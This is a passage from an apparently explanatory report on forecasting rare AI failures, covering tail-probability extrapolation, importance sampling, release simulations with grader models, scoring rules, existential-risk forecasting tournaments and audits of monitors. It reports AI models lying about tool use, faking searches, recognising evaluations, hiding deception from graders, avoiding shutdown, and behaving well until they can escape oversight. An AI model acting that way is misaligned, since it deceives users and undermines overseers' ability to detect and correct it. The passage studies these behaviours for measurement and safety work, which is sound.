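Jones and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, p. A prompt may never produce the behaviour in a test and still have a p of one in 10,000. Their method has four steps:

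1. Measure p for each of a small number of prompts, such as 1,000.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of prompts start at a p of 0.0006%, where −ln p is 12, and the top 0.1% start at 0.012%, where it is 9, so the factor is 0.75. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a −ln p of 6.75, or a p of 0.12%, and the worst in 100,000 should have a p of 0.63%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions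 but does not guarantee it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores (the log-normal method), so ordinary prompts influenced the forecast as much as dangerous ones.

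The average absolute error, the difference between the forecast and actual probability, was below 0.02 for every method. But the average logarithmic error, measured in powers of ten, was 1.7 for the paper's method and 2.4 for the baseline, so the typical misses were factors of about 50 and 250. Since 72% of the forecasts from the paper's method were within a factor of ten of the actual probability, a minority of very large misses probably accounts for much of its average logarithmic error.

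The logarithmic error is the informative one for rare failures, and it can also be small when the absolute error is large. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The probabilities were much higher than before, and so was the absolute error, at 0.172. The logarithmic error was only 0.17, a factor of 1.5.

Neither error distinguishes forecasts that are too low from those that are too high. Jones and colleagues therefore also counted underestimates, which give a developer false reassurance. Their method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time. The log-normal baseline did so 72% of the time, usually by a larger factor. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time. The share of underestimates is useful only alongside a measure of error, because a forecaster who always said 100% would never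 underestimate.

The baseline did much worse at predicting the share of prompts with a p above some threshold. Its average logarithmic error was between 3.3 and 4.0, meaning it was off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, while the new method was off by a factor of 6 to 7. A modest error in the height of the tail had caused a much larger error in the share of prompts beyond a given point.

All these tests drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their prompts when one fails, as real attackers do. Their large sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would cost too much.

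### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version

The extrapolation needs a value of p for each prompt, and measuring a small p by sampling the model directly takes thousands of replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replies needed by using importance sampling. The method shifts the model's internal activations towards harmful answers, then samples from this unsafe version. It weights each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the unsafe version writes an answer 10% of the time and the original 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

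A single reply is a poor test of whether a model will give harmful answers. On 313 plainly harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Estimates from 1,000 samples of the unsafe version mostly agreed with rates measured from 10,000 samples of the original. Across the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling.

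A model's chance of giving a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request. Rewording one request raised the model Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precisely measured rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about what users will encounter. Estimates for many wordings are more useful. In the same study, estimates from 30% of the paraphrases predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well.

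The brute-force measurements are too imprecise to check the smallest estimates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give a rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some published estimates are below one in a billion, and no feasible number of samples could confirm them. The method can also miss a kind of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces, and it requires access to the model's weights.

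### OpenAI's simulated releases

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts against real use, which the other studies could not do. They had an unreleased model write the next reply in old conversations and counted the failures. After release, they used the same graders to count failures in real conversations. Each grader is a language model instructed to recognize one type of misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models. For the newest, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the model was already public.

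Using real conversations also made the test harder to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

They compared the simulation with two baselines. One assumes each failure rate stays the same as the previous model's. The other, Challenging Prompts, uses OpenAI's existing evaluations, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

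The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes, getting 12 of 13 right, while Challenging Prompts got 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and Challenging Prompts got 16. Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong concerned extremist content, where it had found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change.

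Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Williams and colleagues describe the errors with a multiplicative factor,

multiplicative error = max(f/r, r/f),

where f is the forecast and r the measured rate. A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and a forecast of half or double the measured rate has an error of 2. The table shows five of the 20 types of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

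| | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Actual rate | Error, simulation | Error, previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The 21-fold miss came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without them, the largest error for any type would have been about 2.5-fold.

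Over three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The failure types range from a few failures per 100,000 replies to several hundred, so anyone who knew which types are common would get a high correlation. The previous model's rate is a stricter comparison. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than that rate on 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9.

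Williams and colleagues used the logarithmic score instead of the multiplicative error for their preregistered tests. On that score, the simulation did slightly worse on average than the previous model's rate (p = 0.66). It did better than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but they do not treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation would have scored better than the previous rate if fabricated facts had been left out. The logarithmic score weights a relative error by how common the event is, so the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts has an excess loss of 0.00105 nats, more than the 0.00073 for the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The simulation was ahead in the first analysis because someone had copied the previous model's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

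### Zero counts and multiplicative error

Multiplicative error is easy to understand, and it treats a tenfold miss as equally bad at every level of rarity. But if a failure never appears in one of the two samples, the ratio is infinite, and if it appears in neither, the ratio is undefined. Williams and colleagues therefore add half a failure to each count K and one reply to each sample size N:

smoothed rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1).

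Smoothing keeps the ratio finite but makes it depend on the sample sizes. Suppose a simulation of 200,000 replies and a later sample of 700,000 real replies both contain no failures. The smoothed rates are 0.25 and 0.07 per 100,000, so the forecast has an error of 3.5 even though both failure counts are zero. Chance can also produce a large error. If the true rate is one in 100,000 and the forecast is exactly right, a sample of 200,000 replies still has a 14% chance of containing no failures, which would give an error of 4.

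Smoothing also stops the measure from being a proper score. Suppose a forecaster believes that the failure rate is one in a million, and the evaluator will check 100,000 replies. There is a 90% chance of no failures, which would give a smoothed rate of five in a million. The forecaster's expected error is about 6 if they honestly forecast one in a million, but they can reduce it to about 1.2 by forecasting five in a million.

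The measure remains improper when samples are so large that smoothing hardly matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1 per 100,000 and a 10% chance that some hidden flaw makes it 100. The probability that a randomly chosen reply fails is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 per 100,000, and a forecaster who reports that figure gets the best expected logarithmic score. For a forecast f between 1 and 100, the expected multiplicative error is

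0.9f + 10/f,

which is smallest at f = 3.3. If the evaluator averages the logarithm of the error, as Jones and colleagues did, the best report is 1, and the 10% chance of a serious flaw disappears from the forecast altogether.

The Itakura-Saito loss also depends only on the ratio, but it is proper, and its expected value is lowest at 10.9. Multiplicative error is a good way to describe forecasts after the fact, but it should not be used to pick the winning forecaster, especially when the main worry is a small chance of a very high rate.

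### A test with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. For each of three models, they generated new replies in 100,000 of these conversations.

Predictions from the public data had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the public data correctly predicted which would misbehave more often in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Some graders read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Without it, the average error on deceptive and similar behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

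An outsider could therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common in a chat product, but not their precise rates. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may represent the users of other companies' models less well.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, then asked a second model to pick out the real session from a real and a simulated one. The second model chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance, when the first could consult the original session, a copy of the code, and past tool results. Without access to any of these, the figure was 11.6%.

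### Graders with their own error rates

In these studies of language models, the measured rate is usually the share of replies that a grader flags, including its false alarms. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 replies that aren't failures, which would be very good for a detector. If one reply in 100,000 is a real failure, the grader reports 10.9 failures per 100,000, about eleven times the true rate. If the true rate then triples, the reported rate rises only to 12.7 per 100,000.

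When the same grader is used before and after release, its false alarms appear in both the forecast and the measured rate, so the two can agree closely even if most flagged replies are not failures. The close agreement for some of OpenAI's categories shows that the simulation predicts how often the grader will flag replies. Whether it also predicts how often failures occur depends on the grader's precision, which people can estimate by checking a random sample of flagged replies.

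Failures that the grader misses are harder to find. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often relies on the model revealing its intentions in its reasoning, and future models might not reveal them. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that a language-model judge doesn't notice. A measured rate close to zero would then not be evidence that the most dangerous kind of failure is rare.

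### Events that nobody can replay

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Importance sampling may help if the failure consists of a single bad reply, but it helps much less if the failure requires an ability or a kind of use that old conversations do not contain. Replies alone cannot show how often a harmful answer leads to an attack, because that also depends on the user's skill and resources and on other people's defences.

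Society-wide forecasts, such as the experts' 0.3% for a deadly epidemic, have no measured rate. An evaluator could test the same forecasters on simulated disasters, but would need evidence that skill there carries over to real events. Lee and colleagues found that the models' ranking on their benchmark correlated at 0.90 and 0.86 with two leaderboards for forecasting real events, and at 0.37 with a third. Most of that agreement may reflect general ability. After adjusting for a broad index of model capability, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and all three 95% intervals included zero. Those leaderboards also contain few events as rare as a catastrophe, so they provide hardly any evidence about skill at such low probabilities.

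## What can be learned from few events or none

Nobody can replay an epidemic or a real loss of control over an AI system, so evaluators can test a forecast of either only against what happens. They can estimate in advance how many outcomes they would need to tell two forecasts apart.

### Telling 0.1% from 0.2%

Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.1% in every case, and one forecaster says 0.1% while a rival says 0.2%. Each event is twice as likely under the rival's forecast, and each case without an event is about 1.001 times as likely (0.999/0.998) under the correct one. If both forecasts seemed equally believable at the start, the odds in favour of the correct one begin at 1, halve with each event, and grow by a factor of about 1.001 with each case without one.

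The logarithm of those odds is the difference between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores. In each case it grows on average by the rival's excess loss:

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.002) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.998) = −0.000693 + 0.001000 = 0.000307 nats.

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or 2.996 nats. Reaching them therefore takes about 9,750 independent cases on average, which contain about ten events. The table gives the same calculation for other rivals.

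| Rival forecast (true probability 0.1%) | Cases needed | Expected events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,100 | 2 |
| 0.05% | 15,500 | 16 |
| 0.11% | 640,000 | 640 |
| 0.2% | 9,750 | 10 |
| 0.3% | 3,300 | 3 |
| 1% | 440 | 0.4 |

The number of events needed to tell two forecasts apart depends almost entirely on the ratio between them. Telling a forecast of one in a million from a forecast of two in a million takes about ten events, but seeing that many events takes ten million cases.

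Results can easily differ from these averages by chance. After 10,000 cases, there is a 58% chance that the odds have reached 20 to 1 in favour of the correct forecast, and an 8% chance that 15 or more events have occurred, which would put the wrong forecast ahead.

With this much luck, a prize for first place encourages forecasters to gamble. MacKay, whose mathematics department runs football prediction tournaments, points out that people just behind the leader near the end have a reason to give more extreme probabilities than they believe. When he was leading one tournament, he switched to more cautious forecasts to protect his position. Collecting every forecast in advance stops people from reacting to the rankings, but a winner-takes-all prize is still not proper, because it isn't proportional to the score.

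### When nothing has happened

The reasoning that puts an upper bound on a detector's false-alarm rate works for any event that has not yet occurred. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. So after n cases without an event, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

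Cases without an event give only an upper limit on the event's probability. Three thousand such cases favour a forecast of 0.1% over one of 0.2% by 20 to 1, but they also favour 0.01% over 0.1% by 15 to 1, and a forecast of zero over all three.

The limits are very loose for events forecast by the year. Ten years without a deadly epidemic rule out only annual probabilities above 26%. The rule of three would give 30%, because the approximation is poor for small n. If one forecaster says 0.3% a year and another says 1.5%, a decade without an epidemic favours the lower forecast by 1.13 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 247 years without one.

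### Events that come in bursts

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose instead that each successful attacker hijacks ten sessions. At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 sessions still contain ten hijackings on average, but these come from an average of one attacker. The expected difference in score stays the same, but luck matters much more. The wrong forecast of 0.2% now has a 26% chance of scoring better, up from 8%, because it does so whenever two or more attackers succeed. Evidence as strong as ten independent events would require ten successful attackers, or about 100,000 sessions.

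Bursts weaken the rule of three by the same factor. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 sessions would contain no hijackings, so ruling out that rate takes about 30,000 sessions without a hijacking. The problem is worst when all the cases share one hidden cause. If every copy of a model has the same flaw, and the flaw appears only in conditions that have not yet arisen, a billion uneventful sessions may provide no more evidence than one.

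### Simulated tests of earthquake forecasts

Serafini and colleagues studied how often a score can distinguish between two earthquake forecasts. Such forecasts give the probability of at least one earthquake in each bin, where a bin is a small area of the region, a range of magnitudes and a period of time. In the simplest test, one forecast gave every bin a probability of 0.1% and the other gave every bin a third of that.

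They used the number of bins with an earthquake to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true rate, then converted that into an interval for the expected difference in score. They counted a clear preference if the whole interval favoured one forecast, and no preference if it included zero.

The table shows the chance of a clear preference for the correct forecast when the true rate is 0.1%. The figures for 10,000 bins are the published ones, and the other rows apply the same method to other grid sizes that Serafini and colleagues examined.

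| Bins | Expected events | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 13% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 21% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 36% | 53% |

With 10,000 bins, usually neither score favors either forecast. Each score has only a 0.05% chance of clearly favoring the wrong one. If the true rate is 0.033%, both scores clearly favor that forecast only 15% of the time.

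The logarithmic score does better in the table because it penalizes low forecasts more heavily. With 10,000 bins, the higher forecast needs 12 events to get the better logarithmic score and 13 to get the better Brier score. The logarithmic score is not always more sensitive, however. With 20,000 bins and a true rate of 0.033%, the Brier score is more likely to rate one forecast clearly better than the other.

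The confidence interval method requires more evidence than the odds calculation. Ten events in 10,000 bins favour a forecast of 0.1% over one of 0.033% by about 75 to 1, but the confidence interval shows no clear preference between them. The odds calculation assumes that one of the two forecasts is exactly right, whereas the interval includes other possible true rates, such as 0.05%, at which the lower forecast would have the better expected score. Forecasts of catastrophes are unlikely to be exactly right, so the stricter method is usually fairer.

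Real forecasts give different probabilities to different bins, so Serafini and colleagues also simulated earthquakes from a five-year forecast for 8,993 areas of Italy. They calculated 95% intervals using a common approximation that treats average score differences as normally distributed. For the logarithmic score, these intervals contained the true difference 88% to 96% of the time. For the Brier score, the approximation was too unreliable to use. Real earthquakes also cluster, so Serafini and colleagues suggest the Diebold-Mariano test, which allows for correlation between successive score differences.

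### The parimutuel gambling score

Earthquake researchers have also ranked forecasts with the parimutuel gambling score, which treats forecasters as gamblers who share out a pool of bets. Its designers wanted a score that needs no reference forecast and lets forecasters skip some bins. If m is the average of all the forecasts in a bin, a forecaster who said f receives

f/m − 1 if the event occurs, and (1 − f)/(1 − m) − 1 if it does not.

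When the true probability is q, the expected reward is

(f − m)(q − m) / (m(1 − m)).

Suppose the true probability q is 0.1% and three forecasters say 0%, 0.1% and 0.5%, averaging 0.2%. Their expected rewards are 0.0010, 0.0005 and −0.0015. The forecaster who rules the event out earns twice as much as the one who states the true probability. Because the average is too high, forecasts below it gain, and the lowest gains most. If the average were too low, the highest forecast would gain most, so the score would reward exaggeration.

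Serafini and colleagues prove that the score is improper whenever three or more forecasters compete. With two forecasters, it is proper and on average ranks them the same way the Brier score does. But researchers have also used the two-player version to compare each of several forecasts with one reference, then ranked the forecasts by their rewards, which reintroduces the bias. In the simulation with 10,000 bins, a true rate of 0.1% and a reference forecast of 0.5%, this procedure ranked the 0.033% forecast clearly ahead 33% of the time and the correct forecast almost never.

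Finding this fault required no earthquake data. Serafini and colleagues recommend testing any new score on outcomes simulated from a known model. They also recommend working out, before looking at real observations, whether the expected amount of data could separate the forecasts. An evaluator who expects 5,000 cases and a base rate of 0.1% would learn that the data will probably not resolve a threefold disagreement between forecasts, and would still have time to collect more cases or ask about a more common event.

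### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The same check gives a discouraging answer for the best-known forecasts of AI catastrophe. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute organised. Some were experts on particular risks. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

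| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of a catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters'. If 2030 passes without one, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. Even a century without a catastrophe would favour the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% over the experts' 12% by a factor of just 1.11.

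Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

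| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these four outcomes alone favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they may favour the experts by little more than that, because they are far from independent: the same rapid improvement in language models led to all four. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to 1.

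The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off on the two examples the institute gives, the price of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur.

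Accuracy on these short-term questions was also almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so we can't decide which side to believe by finding the most accurate forecasters.

Forecasters who are right about the speed of AI progress may also still be wrong about how dangerous advanced AI would be. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so the two groups still differed by a factor of six under the same assumption.

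### Scoring forecasters against each other

For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with two separate teams of skilled forecasters. Each person tries to match the other team's median, and the prize shrinks as the squared distance from that median grows. An evaluator can pay out within days, even if the question concerns the next century.

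The idea is that people who expect the other team to work hard and honestly can best predict its answer by looking for the truth themselves. But any answer is stable if everyone expects everyone else to give it, because nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. In one of the paper's examples, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win only if they agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If they all know that at least one of them always does the serious work, and expect careful work to lead to the same answer, only 500 million remains stable.

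Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They promised one group prizes for accuracy under a Brier-type score and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, which is the reciprocal method. A control group could win the same prizes only by lottery. The median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average (lower is better), was −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a measure that also used people's estimates of the range of outcomes, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes (−0.51 against −0.61).

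This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder on ordinary questions that resolve in less than four weeks, but weak evidence about catastrophes. Skilled forecasters share plenty of data and regular feedback on the price of oil, so their median is likely to be close to the truth. But their estimates of the risk of human extinction may share a mistake that nothing has ever corrected. A person who believes the risk is 1% but expects the other team's median to be 0.1% maximizes the prize by saying 0.1%.

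Private information causes a similar problem, because there is no reward for using a fact that the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. But people who read the same sources don't find facts independently. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. The organisers can make this harder by keeping team membership secret.

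In the tournament, the people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among AI experts, the median estimated chance of extinction by 2100 was 3% overall and 0.24% for the top fifth, which was only five people. Among superforecasters, it was 0.38% overall and 0.088% for the top fifth. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasting with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

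### Earlier and milder events

Another approach is to score forecasters on events that should give some warning of a catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that a useful warning sign must be informative and reasonably likely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of a war that ends humanity, but they put its probability below 0.001%. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea might have a 1% to 10% probability, but would hardly change the long-term risk.

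The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such signs in its 2023 project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it looked for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of that probability was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%.

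One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The institute suggests that better questions are hard to find because people who expected a single answer to remove most of their disagreement would probably disagree less already.

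An early-warning question can be used to identify who predicted the warning sign correctly, but not whether they are right about what the sign means. Checking that would require a record of catastrophes that did and did not follow such signs.

Milder incidents are more common, but they can create a false sense of precision. Suppose a million sessions contain 1,000 hijackings, none of which did catastrophic harm. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of hijackings that are catastrophic, or three catastrophic hijackings per million sessions. Applying the rule directly to the million sessions gives the same limit. The 1,000 hijackings improve on it only if the evaluator assumes something about how milder and worse incidents are related.

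Estimating the frequency of catastrophes from smaller incidents requires an assumption about how frequency falls with severity, such as that incidents become ten times rarer each time the financial loss grows tenfold. Counts of small and medium losses could test that pattern within their own range, but not for catastrophic losses. The pattern may also fail to hold because developers fix the failures they see most often. And a system that behaves well until it has a real chance to escape human control would produce no milder incidents to count.

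### Misses that nobody finds

The calculations so far assume that people notice an event when it occurs. Checking alerts shows a monitor's precision but not its misses. If nobody checks the sessions without alerts, the hit rate and the base rate are unknown, and so is every measure that depends on either, including the Peirce score, the EDI and AUROC.

A random audit of sessions without an alert can put an upper limit on the number of misses. In the example of a million sessions, the invented monitor catches 800 hijackings and leaves 989,210 sessions unflagged. Suppose auditors check 3,000 of those at random and find no hijackings. By the rule of three, fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged sessions were hijacked, so up to about 990 hijackings could remain hidden. The middle column of the table shows what this implies, and the last column shows the same audit when only ten of the million sessions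 were hijacked and the monitor caught eight.

| | 1,000 hijackings | 10 hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the monitor | 800 | 8 |
| Possibly hidden after the audit | 0 to 990 | 0 to 990 |
| Possible hit rate | 45% to 100% | 0.8% to 100% |
| Possible base rate | 0.08% to 0.18% | 0.0008% to 0.1% |

The true hit rate is 80% in both columns. With 1,000 hijackings, a larger audit helps a lot. If auditors checked 30,000 unflagged sessions and found six hijackings, which is about the expected number, the 95% interval for the hit rate would be 65% to 92%.

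With ten hijackings, the audit of 3,000 sessions provides almost no information about the hit rate. Showing that the monitor catches at least half of them would require auditing about 280,000 sessions, or 28% of those without an alert, and finding no missed hijackings. The chance of finding none would be only 51%, because the audit might include either of the two hijackings the monitor actually missed.

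Checking the most suspicious unflagged sessions would probably find more misses for the same effort, but it would give no upper limit on the number of misses among the less suspicious ones. The limits also assume that auditors recognise every hijacking they see. If they recognise only half, up to about 1,980 hijackings could remain hidden after an audit of 3,000 sessions that found none, and the lowest possible hit rate in the example with 1,000 hijackings falls from 45% to 29%.
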